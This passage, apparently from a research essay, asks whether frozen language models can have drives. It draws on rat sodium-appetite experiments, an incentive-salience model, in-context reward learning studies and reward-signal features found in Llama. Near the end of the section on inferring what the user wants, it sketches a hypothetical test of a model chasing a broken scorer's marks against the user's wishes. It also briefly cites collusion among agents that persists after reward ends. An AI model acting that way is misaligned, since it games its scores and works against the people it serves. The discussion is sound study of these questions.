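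Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats by squirting solutions into their mouths through a tube. One solution, which rats won't usually drink by choice, contained 9 per cent salt, about three times as much as seawater. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound just before each squirt of salt solution. Another lever, on the opposite side and with a different sound, came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats could not trigger or prevent the squirts.

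After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that create a strong need for sodium, and the next day they presented the levers without either solution.

When the salt lever first appeared that day, the rats went to it within seconds and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. None of them had tasted the salt since the injections, so their only memories of it were unpleasant. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever hardly changed, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, most of the rats made the licking movements rats make when they taste something good.

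Later that day the rats tasted the strong salt solution, and they now reacted to it mostly with pleasure. Tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. Once the rats had recovered their sodium balance, the lever stopped attracting them and to some extent repelled them again, although they had not tasted the solution again.

Quick learning during the test can't account for the result, even though the rats' brains were working normally. Suppose the lever had a learned value of −1.25 and no solution followed it. The prediction error would be $\delta = 0 + 0 - (-1.25) = 1.25$, and each such trial would raise the lever's value a little. But the error shrinks as the value approaches zero, so these trials could at most make the lever neutral, not attractive, and they could have no effect until the first trial was over.

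*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) recounts that psychologists once used "drive" for an unpleasant inner state that an animal acts to reduce. Escaping such a state does not fully explain why the rats gnawed the metal lever, since gnawing it supplied no sodium and never had. The cue itself had become attractive. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that marks recent activity in neurons. In the midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons, the protein rose more than fourfold when sodium-depleted rats encountered the salt lever. Depletion alone had no significant effect there.

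Rats are born with the machinery for sodium appetite, and in the experiment they learned only that a lever goes with saltiness. The drive never needed rewards in the animal's own lifetime, and it used the learned association as soon as that became useful. The experiment therefore doesn't show a learned drive outlasting its learning.

The rats' response was also simple, since they only approached a cue. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge earlier studies in which newly depleted rats failed to take actions that would have earned them salt until they had tasted it in the new state. In other studies, depleted rats did press more on a lever that had brought salt, but the lever was a cue for salt as well as a means of getting it, so its attraction as a cue could explain the pressing. The salt experiment is excellent evidence that wanting can change without new learning, but weaker evidence that the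 changed wanting can immediately direct flexible action. Devaluation tests give better evidence of flexible action.

### A change of value without relearning

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a model of such changes. "Incentive salience" is their term for the pull of a cue. In an ordinary temporal-difference model, that pull is the learned value, and it changes only as the animal experiences new outcomes. Zhang and colleagues leave the learned value alone and modify it at the moment when the animal meets the cue:

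$$\tilde V(s_t) = \tilde r(r_t,\kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the present situation, including the cue, and $\tilde V(s_t)$ is the cue's pull. $r_t$ is the learned value of the reward that goes with the cue, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the learned value of what comes next, which the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks because it lies further off. The factor $\kappa$ (kappa) stands for the state of the body and brain. It equals 1 when the state is the same as during learning, rises above 1 with appetite and falls below 1 with satiety. The function $\tilde r$ takes one of two forms:

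$$\tilde r = \kappa\, r_t \quad\text{(multiplicative)} \qquad\qquad \tilde r = r_t + \log\kappa \quad\text{(additive)}$$

With $\kappa = 1$, both give back $r_t$, and the model reduces to ordinary temporal-difference learning.

For the salt cue, Zhang and colleagues simulate the learning with the curve $V(t) = A(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$. The value starts at zero and moves towards a limit $A$ at a speed that depends on the time constant $\tau$. They set $A = -1.3$ and $\tau = 3$ and let the learning run for ten steps:

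$$V(10) = -1.3\,(1 - e^{-10/3}) \approx -1.25$$

Then the state of the body shifts. In the additive form, with natural logarithms, the pull becomes $-1.25 + \ln\kappa$. It turns positive once $\ln\kappa$ exceeds 1.25, which happens when $\kappa$ passes about 3.5. (With logarithms to base 10, $\kappa$ would have to reach about 18, far above any value in the simulation.) Some of the simulated values of $\kappa$ give these results:

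| κ | Additive form | Multiplicative form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −2.86 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 2 | −0.56 | −2.51 |
| 4 | +0.13 | −5.01 |
| 5 | +0.36 | −6.27 |

Multiplying by a positive number cannot turn disgust into attraction, and here a stronger appetite would make the lever more repellent. A negative multiplier would change the sign but also reverse the order. If three salt solutions have learned values of −0.4, −0.8 and −1.2, multiplying by −1 makes the worst the best, whereas adding 1.6 to each gives 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 and keeps them in order. Zhang and colleagues prefer the additive form for reversals because in real cases the most liked item in a family often remains the least disliked when the whole family becomes unpleasant.

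The multiplicative form suits cases where a pull grows or shrinks without changing sign. Zhang and colleagues apply it to rats that heard one cue, then a second, and then received sugar. The second cue comes directly before the sugar, so its pull is $\kappa r$, while the first cue's pull is $\gamma r$, which doesn't depend on $\kappa$. Amphetamine should therefore boost the second cue's pull most, and recordings from the ventral pallidum, a brain region that carries reward signals, fitted this prediction. But the rats still received sugar in those tests, so the recordings rule out new learning less clearly than the salt experiment does.

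The model makes the phrase "drives outlast learning" more precise. The rat's learned value stays at −1.25 throughout, and its behaviour reverses because the value it acts on depends on both the learned value and another term. But the model describes the reversal better than it explains it, because a modeller can choose the form to suit the case and $\kappa$ to suit the size of the effect, so many results would fit. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody measured $\kappa$ in the rats. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* presents a more constrained alternative, in which the corresponding term tracks how far the body has drifted from its normal balance.

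Zhang and colleagues stipulate that each appetite has its own $\kappa$, which acts on the cues for its own reward. But a stored value of −1.25 doesn't record that the lever predicted salt, so it can't determine which $\kappa$ applies to that lever. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats must have stored what the lever predicted, saltiness, separately from how bad it had been. Their brains could then re-evaluate saltiness in the new state. On this account, a system that stored only the results of past reward could not have done what the rats did, however strong its appetite.

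### What could play the part of κ in a frozen model

Unlike a frozen model, a rat in these experiments has a body whose state can change and a brain that can still learn during the test.

The rats approached the salt lever before the test could teach them anything, so their ability to learn matters less than it might seem. But the experimenters did not switch off that ability, and the salt lever activated the region that releases dopamine. A defender of the reward theory of desire can therefore accept every result and still say that the rats wanted salt because their reward-learning system was intact. The salt experiment counts against the idea that present wanting merely repeats past reward, but it leaves open whether an animal permanently unable to learn would want anything.

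The body's role is harder to reproduce in a frozen model. The weights correspond to what the rat had learned, so any counterpart to $\kappa$ has to come from the context or from someone interfering with the computation. Context can have a similar effect. When Gilg and colleagues told a model that it adored cheese, its choices changed at once without any change to its weights, much as $\kappa$ changes while the lever's learned value stays fixed.

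But nobody told the rats that they adored salt, whereas a prompt telling a model that it adores something comes close to an instruction, and models are trained extensively to follow instructions. The rats' state was also new to them, while a model has read countless descriptions of people who love cheese, are thirsty or have run out of money, and may have learned its response to such descriptions during training. However, evolution had prepared the rats for a shortage they had never met, and training on human text arguably prepares a model in a comparable way. A model would need to show a shift in preference that nobody had spelled out for it. For example, a prompt might mention only that some resource had run low, and the model would have to start favouring whatever it had learned elsewhere would supply that resource.

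An appetite also regulates itself. Once the depleted rat eats salt, its sodium recovers and the lever no longer attracts it. An agent could have something like this if its context included a running balance that its actions raised and lowered, but that balance would be a live reward channel. An experimenter could avoid this by adapting Robinson and Berridge's design, setting the shortage at the start of an episode and counting only the agent's first choice, before any outcome has come back.

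Altering a model's internal activity while it runs would be closer still to the injections, because it changes the state without describing it. The experimenter would have to know which part of the activity to alter and show, as Robinson and Berridge did with the sugar lever, that other preferences did not change.

Perhaps an ordinary model has no equivalent of $\kappa$. It could still have a drive, because a standing tendency need not rise and fall. But Robinson and Berridge changed their rats' appetite without changing what the rats had learned, and so showed that the rats were doing more than replaying an old value. An experimenter could not do the same with such a model, because it would have no appetite to change.

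## The view that rewards in the prompt are enough

According to the third view, a model with frozen weights can still be affected by the results of its actions, because it can do better on its next attempt when its prompt includes the scores of its earlier ones. The first two views assume that freezing the weights prevents this.

The usual name for such improvement is in-context reinforcement learning. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define it by what an agent does while nobody updates its weights. In the simplest version, with $t$ counting the attempts at a task:

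$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid s_t, C_t),\qquad C_t=(\tau_1,r_1,\;\tau_2,r_2,\;\ldots,\;\tau_{t-1},r_{t-1}),\qquad \theta \text{ fixed}$$

The agent draws its action $a_t$ from a policy $\pi_\theta$ that depends on the current situation $s_t$ and the context $C_t$. The context lists the earlier attempts, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_{t-1}$, each followed by its reward $r$. Since $\theta$ stays fixed across attempts, any steady improvement has to come from the growth of $C_t$. Run and Ding require the context to contain evidence that the model can use to adjust its later decisions to suit the task, so a prompt that merely affects an answer doesn't count. Their definition is only about behaviour, so an agent can meet it whether or not it wants anything.

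The idea dates back to at least 2016, when two groups, led by Yan Duan and Jane Wang, trained networks to pick up a new task from their own recent actions and rewards. Laskin and colleagues gave the method its present name in 2023. They trained a model on the recorded histories of a learning algorithm, and it reproduced the algorithm's gradual improvement within its context, even on problems where the best choices were the opposite of those in training. Later systems follow the same pattern. For example, *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weights fixed during the test while an initially empty prompt fills with the agent's experience.

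Such systems were trained to pursue reward in new settings. Any tendency they have to pursue it was in the weights before the test began, and they use the context only to find where the reward is. An ordinary language model has not been trained this way, so its response to a list of scores is harder to predict.

### Song and colleagues' procedure

Song and colleagues kept their method as plain as they could, so that no clever machinery around the model could take the credit for an improvement. It runs as follows:

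1. Build a prompt from the stored record of earlier attempts (empty at first), a description of the task, and an instruction about how to use the record.
2. Let the model write a response.
3. Score the response, or each step of it. The scorer can be the task's own rules, a separate reward model, or the same language model with a different prompt.
4. Add the response and its scores to the record, with the word "Reward" before each number.
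5. Go back to the first step, for as many attempts as planned.

On even-numbered attempts, the researchers ask the model for a response completely different from every earlier one, and on odd-numbered attempts, they ask for one that will achieve higher rewards. In a second version, the model chooses which of the two to do on each attempt.

One of their tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4.1 began one attempt with 10 − 4 = 6. A second copy of GPT-4.1 scored this step 3, the highest mark, because 6 × (13 − 9) would still make 24. The next step was 13 − 6 = 7, which scored 0 because the remaining numbers, 7 and 9, cannot make 24. On the next attempt, the prompt included both steps with their scores.

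Song and colleagues compared their method with several others, including three that use repeated attempts. The simplest makes many independent attempts and keeps the best. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer in words and revises it, and in Reflexion, it writes a reflection after each attempt and reads it before the next. ScienceWorld, the other task in the table, is a simulated set of rooms where an agent does school science experiments by typing commands. For this task, the simulation supplied the rewards, and the agent was the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

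| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, average best score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Rewards in the context, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Rewards in the context, model decides | 84% | 87 |

A problem in the Game of 24 counts as solved if any of the 50 attempts solved it. The comparison with independent attempts is fair because those also had 50 chances, and a perfect checker picked out the successes. In ScienceWorld, Self-Refine and Reflexion also had access to rewards, so the smaller gap there mostly reflects how the model is shown its results.

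In the creative writing task, the model had to write four paragraphs, each ending in one of four unrelated sentences. An automatic judge preferred the reward method's output to Self-Refine's in 86 per cent of comparisons and to Reflexion's in 59 per cent. On problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B without its extended reasoning mode solved 23 per cent on its own, 43 per cent with Self-Refine and 47 per cent with the reward method. With extended reasoning, it solved 83 per cent with Self-Refine and 80 per cent with the reward method.

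Song and colleagues call their evidence a duck test, meaning that a process that behaves like reinforcement learning in enough ways probably is reinforcement learning. The scores go up, the model trades off exploring against exploiting, and a longer record of attempts helps. Performance fell when they kept only the last three attempts in the context or set every reward to zero. It fell a good deal when they removed the rewards and asked each time only for something different.

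Neither of the last two runs isolates the reward very well. Setting every reward to zero still gives the model information, and that information is false because it labels good attempts as failures. The other run removed the scores but also required the model to always do something different, which would stop it from settling on a good answer even with scores. Reinforcement learning would predict the drop in performance with a shorter record, but so would any kind of learning from examples.

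A better test used 30 research papers that appeared after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. The model saw only a paper's title and had to write its abstract, and the reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that turned up in the attempt. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. With rewards in the context, the model was still improving late in a run of 200 attempts and got to 0.59. It could not have remembered these abstracts, so the scores must have guided it somehow. (Longer or more varied abstracts also tend to score higher on a measure of this kind, so part of the gain may owe little to the content of the papers.)

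### Later tests of the reward itself

*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) removed the outside scorer. Before a model answers a question, it practises on similar questions without supplied answers. It answers each practice question eight times, the most common answer counts as correct, and the model gets a message such as "Well done!" if it agreed with the majority. It then comments on its own reasoning, and the whole exchange goes into the context for the real question. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 7.9 to 18.8 per cent.

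Performance declined in the later rounds even as the record grew, and another model, Qwen3-8B, fell below its starting level on one set of competition problems after six rounds and again after ten. Jiang and colleagues blame contradictory material accumulating in a long context. Their method also combines rewards with worked examples, written feedback and voting, so its success can't establish that the rewards caused the gains.

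Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) separated these ingredients in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, and their results count against the third view. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B repeated attempts at programming problems and ScienceWorld tasks, and varied only the number beside each stored attempt. They used the true reward, a flipped reward, a random number or no number at all. In the flipped condition, a program that passed 90 per cent of its tests was labelled as if it had passed 10 per cent.

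The model did clearly better with a record containing true rewards than with no record, which reproduces the basic effect. But it did about as well when the record had random rewards or no rewards. With flipped rewards, it did slightly worse on the programming problems but still much better than with no record. If the rewards in the prompt had steered the model as rewards do in training, flipping them should have pushed it towards its worst programs.

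In a second experiment, Kwon and colleagues gave six models identical stored attempts and again changed only the rewards. In 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, results were better with a record than without one, but true rewards beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of those 147. This count is somewhat biased against rewards because it includes ties as evidence against them. For example, true rewards could not beat the others on an easy problem where every condition got a perfect score.

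Earlier attempts at the same problem helped the model, whatever their quality. It did as well when the researchers shuffled the lines of the stored programs or inserted errors that stopped them from running. Its average score roughly halved when the attempts were at a different problem. Attempts from a run with rewards were as useful as independent attempts on the programming problems and less useful in ScienceWorld, although reinforcement learning should lead an agent to better experience than chance does.

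Kwon and colleagues then measured how much more likely the model is to repeat an attempt when that attempt is in the record. They compared the attempt's average log-probability per token with and without it in the record. With no rewards shown, including the worst of ten attempts raised this average by 0.416, which makes each token about one and a half times as likely on average. Adding rewards and labelling the worst attempt as the best raised it by a further 0.058. They therefore put the effect of a reward at about 14 per cent of the effect of seeing the attempt.

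The figure understates the effect of rewards in one respect. When the model wrote new programs, it reproduced the best of the ten attempts 1.1 per cent of the time without any record, 1.8 per cent with a record that had no rewards, and 3.0 per cent with a record that had true ones, so adding rewards raised the rate more than showing the attempts alone did. For the worst attempt, the rates were 0.7, 3.1 and 2.5 per cent. A true low score made the model slightly less likely to repeat the failure, but still over three times as likely as if it had never seen it. Telling the model not to imitate repeated failures made almost no difference. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its rate to 13.2 per cent, a far larger change than any reward produced.

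Both groups agree that models read the rewards in the prompt. Song and colleagues examined attention heads in Qwen3-32B, which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, and found that in 29 per cent of them, attention to a past response went up or down with its reward. The groups disagree about how much the rewards contribute, perhaps partly because their experiments differed. Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models and showed at most ten attempts at a time. Song and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1 or its smaller version and filled the context as far as possible. In the Game of 24, they also scored every step, which locates mistakes in a way that a single pass rate for a whole program cannot.

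Still, Kwon and colleagues ran the cleaner controls. An improving score is poor evidence that a model is responding to reward, since a list of its own attempts can produce much of the same improvement. Anyone who cites in-context learning as evidence that a frozen model has a live reward channel needs to show that the outcomes affect the model's behavior, most simply by changing them.

### When the reward changes or stops

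When scores stop arriving in a conversation, the earlier scores stay in the context and the model processes them again for each response, whereas ending scoring in training leaves the weights as they were. The model's old behaviour can fade in the conversation because new failures outweigh the old successes, which resembles extinction in a rat, or because the context fills up and the old successes drop out, which does not.

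The reward-absent runs don't show which happens. Song and colleagues set the rewards to zero from the first attempt, and Kwon and colleagues left them out from the start, so the model never had a reward to lose in either case. A proper withdrawal test would reward a behaviour for a while and then stop. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, found that behaviour formed under reward often continued after the reward ended, and that wiping the agents' memory stopped it.

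More researchers have studied reversals, in which the option that used to be rewarded becomes the unrewarded one. Run and Ding point out that a longer record usually provides more evidence while the task stays the same, but after a change, part of the record is evidence about the old task. An agent then has to work out which part to ignore.

Language models are often poorly placed to learn from rewards in the prompt, because they stick to early choices even when nothing changes. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) describes a test in which three models chose between two planets that each yielded gold a quarter of the time. Neither planet was better, and people split their choices about evenly. At the least random setting, each model chose one planet at least 80 per cent of the time in at least 90 per cent of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5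 switched planets after only 3 per cent of their losses.

The same researchers then made the better planet change during the game, as Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, describe. Each choice won or lost 100 coins. One planet paid off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, then the odds switched or became equal, up to 16 trials later. The prompt contained the full record of choices and outcomes, a warning that the better planet might change several times, and an instruction to collect as many coins as possible. These are the averages when the order of the changes was random, beside figures for people:

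| Player | Switches after a loss | Trials spent on the old best planet after a change | Wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3 | 21% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 10.9 | 131 |
| Humans | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

Since no set of odds lasted more than 16 trials, DeepSeek's average of 27 means that it often stuck to its planet through the following change as well. Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted a learning model to the choices, in which each outcome moves the value of the chosen planet part of the way towards the result:

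$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \eta\,(r-Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the value of the planet, $r$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, with separate rates for wins and losses. Suppose a planet's value is 0.8 and the player loses. The value drops to −0.56 with the loss rate fitted to people (0.755), but only to 0.75 with the loss rate fitted to DeepSeek when the changes came in a fixed order (0.026). These rates only summarise a pattern of choices, and nobody has found a stored $Q$ inside DeepSeek.

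Some of this caution is sensible, because when the better planet fails one time in five, leaving it after a single loss is usually a mistake. Gemini-3 won almost exactly as often as people did while switching less than half as readily. Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 also eventually left the old planet because it stopped giving rewards. Their weights and instructions had not changed, so the outcomes in the context must have changed their behaviour.

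Results on other tasks vary widely. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Centaur, a language model further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, shifted only weakly after a complete reversal, and in some runs it repeated the old choice to the end. Two papers used a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without notice. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models typically adapted faster than people to both positive and negative feedback. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that every model tested did substantially worse than people, and that errors from following the old rule did not become less frequent as the new rule continued.

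The history in a model's context can itself cause the model to fail. Kennedy and Nowak (2024), in *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, found that some models failed to switch between two tasks within one context, although they could do each task in a separate context. Starting fresh restores the ability because it removes the history that interfered. This kind of persistence is weak evidence of a drive, since a model that tends to continue whatever pattern is in its context would show it too.

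### Working out what someone wants

The main objection to the third view is that rewards in the prompt can change a model's behaviour without showing that it has a drive. Song and colleagues put the word "Reward" before each number and, on half the attempts, asked for responses that would achieve higher rewards. A model trained to follow instructions may be using the scores only to find out what the researchers want. Similarly, in the children's game where one player hides a key and calls out "warmer" and "colder", the other player uses the calls to find the key because they already want to play, and doesn't come to want the key itself.

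This reading has a simple mathematical form. Let $z$ stand for one version of what the task requires:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s,C)=\sum_z p(z\mid C)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid s,z)$$

The model weighs each possible requirement by its likelihood given the context, $p(z\mid C)$, and acts accordingly. New scores change only these likelihoods, not how the model would act under each requirement, which is fixed in the weights.

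As an invented example using the two lists from earlier, suppose a model picks the longer list with probability 0.9 if the user wants the longer one and 0.1 if the user wants the shorter. It initially assigns a probability of 1/8 to the user wanting the longer list, so it picks that list with probability 0.2. It picks the longer list once, and "Reward: 1" then appears in its context. This result is nine times as likely if the user wants the longer list as if the user wants the shorter. The model's probability that the user wants the longer list rises to 9/16, and its probability of picking that list rises to 0.55. That is a bigger jump than the training update produced from the same starting point, but it disappears with the context. If the label had been "Penalty: 1", the probability of picking the longer list would have fallen to 0.11. In training, the label could make no difference because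 the score is never in the model's input.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) provides good evidence that models can make such inferences. In its task, the player learned from money outcomes whether to answer "left" or "right" to four nonsense words. Every so often, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A player that had learned a separate value for each word would have to get each one wrong before correcting it. Models recovered this slowly in some sessions, but in others they needed only one error. In these fast sessions, accuracy fell to nearly zero on the first trial after the reversal and rose to about 80 per cent on the next, which used a word the model had not yet seen under the new rule. People recovered to over 90 per cent, and more of their sessions showed this fast recovery. Among the models with public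 weights, larger ones recovered this way more often.

No reward for the second word could have taught the model its new answer, so it must have treated the error as evidence about the whole situation. But this doesn't rule out that the model had a drive. The rats that pressed less for food they had come to dislike were also combining pieces of information, and their flexibility was the best evidence that they were working for the food. An agent with a drive would use inference to find new ways to satisfy it. The objection counts only against the claim that the aim comes from the rewards, and the aim may have come from an instruction or from earlier training.

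*Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies* (Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt, 2026) describes an experiment in which four models repeatedly chose an opponent, Sam or Alex, for rock–paper–scissors. For 40 trials the better choice won 70 per cent of the time, and for the next 40 the odds were reversed. When the prompt included a remark such as that Sam was not very good at the game, all four models responded less to the reversal. The paper reports near-complete rigidity in GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1, while Claude Opus 4.5 remained flexible. A single remark could therefore outweigh the results of dozens of games. People are also slow to notice changed results when they have a rule to follow, but the experiment does suggest that models weigh scores in a prompt against other statements as evidence.

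Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues found in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* that models learned more from outcomes that were better than expected than from worse ones. This difference disappeared when the task did not imply that anyone was choosing. A theory of neutral inference has to explain this, because a model that only tallied evidence would have no obvious reason to treat the results of choices differently. But agents that the researchers trained to learn well in context showed similar patterns, so the asymmetry may be a useful way of learning rather than a sign that the model cares how its choices turn out.

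Several controls would help to separate a drive for the score from an attempt to work out what the user wants:

- **Unlabelled rewards.** Print the number without the word "Reward", or give it a neutral name, and see whether the model still pursues it. Neither Song and colleagues nor Kwon and colleagues did this. Removing the number altogether, as Kwon and colleagues did, is a different test. An improvement would not be conclusive either, since a model can guess that a number after each attempt is a mark.
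- **No instruction to maximise.** Song and colleagues ran their method without any instruction about how to use the record. The run kept the "Reward" label, and it is not among those they list as performing best. Kwon and colleagues gave no order to seek higher scores in their programming prompt, and they did give one in ScienceWorld. True rewards added little in both cases.
- **A fresh start.** Both readings predict that the improvement will vanish along with the old scores, so this test can't separate them. It does show that whatever the scores produced belonged to the episode, and so fell short of a standing tendency.

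A drive should also carry over to new situations within the same episode, but the evidence on this is mostly negative. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, attempts at one problem did not help with another, and Jiang and colleagues found practice from a different subject clearly less useful than practice from the same one. Both groups were looking for better answers, though, and neither tested whether a model that had earned reward for one kind of outcome would seek that outcome in a later task where nobody mentioned it.

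The most informative experiment would make the scores conflict with what the user wants. After a run of rewarded attempts, the experimenter would tell the model that the scorer is broken and gives high marks to bad work, then ask for good work while the scores continue. A model that had used the scores to find out what the user wanted should start ignoring them at once. A model that kept giving high-scoring answers might only be repeating old ones, so the experimenter would also have to change which answers earned high marks. If the model then found new ways to earn them against the user's stated wishes, inference about those wishes could no longer explain its behaviour. The scores might still have either created the drive or given an existing one something to pursue. To find out which, the experimenter would offer the broken scorer to the same model in a new conversation, before it had earned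 any marks.

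## Reward signals inside frozen models

Researchers can't tell why a model responds to scores from the response alone, so some have looked inside the network. A frozen model could still estimate future reward and detect when reward differs from its estimate, as an animal's reward system does, because its internal activity changes with the input even when its weights are fixed. Several groups have found such estimates, but it is much less clear that they influence what a model does.

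### The prediction error and how to look for it

For an agent that chooses between actions, the reward prediction error $\delta$ from the monkey experiment and the learning that follows from it take this form:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t),\qquad Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\delta_t$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The term with $\max$ is the value of the best action in the next situation, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. An agent that follows this rule is doing Q-learning.

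Suppose a game consists of two successive choices, and only the second earns a reward, which is 10 points. All values start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. In the first round, the first choice produces no error, and the second produces an error of 10, which raises its value to 5. When the agent makes the same first choice in the next round, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, and the value of that choice rises to 2.25, although it earns no reward itself. A myopic agent, with $\gamma = 0$, would never learn to value the first choice.

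Researchers look for such quantities in a language model by recording its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 of these numbers per token.

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some quantity from the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results. If a probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about that quantity, but the original model may not use it.

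A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each set of activations from a list of features, without being given a target quantity to predict. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at once. Researchers then check whether any feature rises and falls with the quantity they care about. To find out whether the model uses a feature, they switch it off, or steer the model by adding a chosen pattern to its activations, and check how its output changes.

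### A prediction error in Llama

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to report a reward prediction error inside a large language model. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B a game much like the invented one. A move left or right led to a state called Apple or Orange and gave no reward, and a second move left or right brought a fixed reward. They prompted Llama to maximise reward and to explore more at the beginning. Llama played 100 separate runs of 30 episodes each, and any learning happened in context. The researchers chose the moves in the first seven episodes at random so that Llama would see a range of outcomes.

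Llama often found the best route, while a smaller version with 8 billion weights played at about chance level. The researchers compared Llama's choices with those of three simple learners, using a misfit score where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729, the myopic learner 2,864, and a learner that repeats its most frequent moves 5,745, which is worse than guessing. The last result matters because copying explained much of the apparent learning in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. Q-learning's lead over the myopic learner is less impressive because it is the sum of very small differences over thousands of choices.

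In layer 34, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error of the fitted Q-learning agent, which accounts for about a third of the variation. It was the best match from a search through the features of all 80 layers, and picking the best match this way tends to overstate the correlation. In other versions of the game, where the rewards or the routes changed midway through a run, the feature jumped at the surprising events, as the prediction error did.

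Llama played significantly worse when the researchers switched this feature off, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Forcing the feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the traces of value and prediction error in later layers. As a control, they switched off the layer 34 feature least related to the prediction error, and the choices looked no less like Q-learning. That feature may have been almost inactive already, so a control feature about as active as the first would have been more convincing. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model, trained their autoencoders separately for each task, and don't know how Llama computes the signal.

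Two further experiments in the same paper suggest that this feature serves some function other than learning, although a defender of the dopamine-based theory of desire might welcome it as the learning mechanism that frozen models seemed to lack.

In the first, Llama read the moves and rewards of Q-learning agents crossing a five-by-five grid and predicted each agent's next move. Although the agents, not Llama, received the rewards, Llama's features tracked the agents' prediction errors. The researchers picked four features with correlations of at least 0.75, which were higher than those in the game Llama played itself. Switching off these four features made Llama's predictions clearly worse.

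The second experiment had no rewards at all. Llama read a long sequence of words produced by a random walk around a network of 15 points, and predicted the next word. An agent can learn which points tend to follow which by a version of the same rule, with visits in place of rewards:

$$\delta_t = \mathbf{1}_{s_t} + \gamma M(s_{t+1},\cdot) - M(s_t,\cdot)$$

Here $M(s,\cdot)$ lists how often the agent expects to visit each point in the future, starting from $s$, and $\mathbf{1}_{s_t}$ marks its current point. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with this error, whereas the strongest correlation for plain surprise at the next word was 0.18. Switching the feature off cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent.

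So a signal can have the form of a reward prediction error, and a model can depend on it, even when there is no reward to pursue. Demircan and colleagues suggest that such signals help a model predict text by giving it a more general picture of what is going on. Other work shows that prediction alone can produce internal states that a model relies on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six models with sequences from random processes with hidden states. Probes could recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states, and altering the models' representations of these probabilities changed their predictions.

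### "Value" and "dopamine" neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied models solving mathematics problems. They trained a probe to estimate the chance that a model's final answer would be correct, counting a correct answer as a reward of 1. Then they removed the neurons (here, single numbers in a layer's list of activations) that the probe relied on least. The probe did about as well with fewer than 1 per cent of the layer's neurons. They called the remaining neurons "value neurons", by analogy with the brain.

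Their "dopamine neurons" track changes in the chance of success. The researchers split each solution into paragraphs and had the model complete the solution several times from the end of each paragraph. If the success rate was 70 per cent before a paragraph and 20 per cent after it, the prediction error for that paragraph was −0.5, ignoring discounting. A second probe learned to predict these errors, again needing only a small share of neurons. One neuron's activation peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

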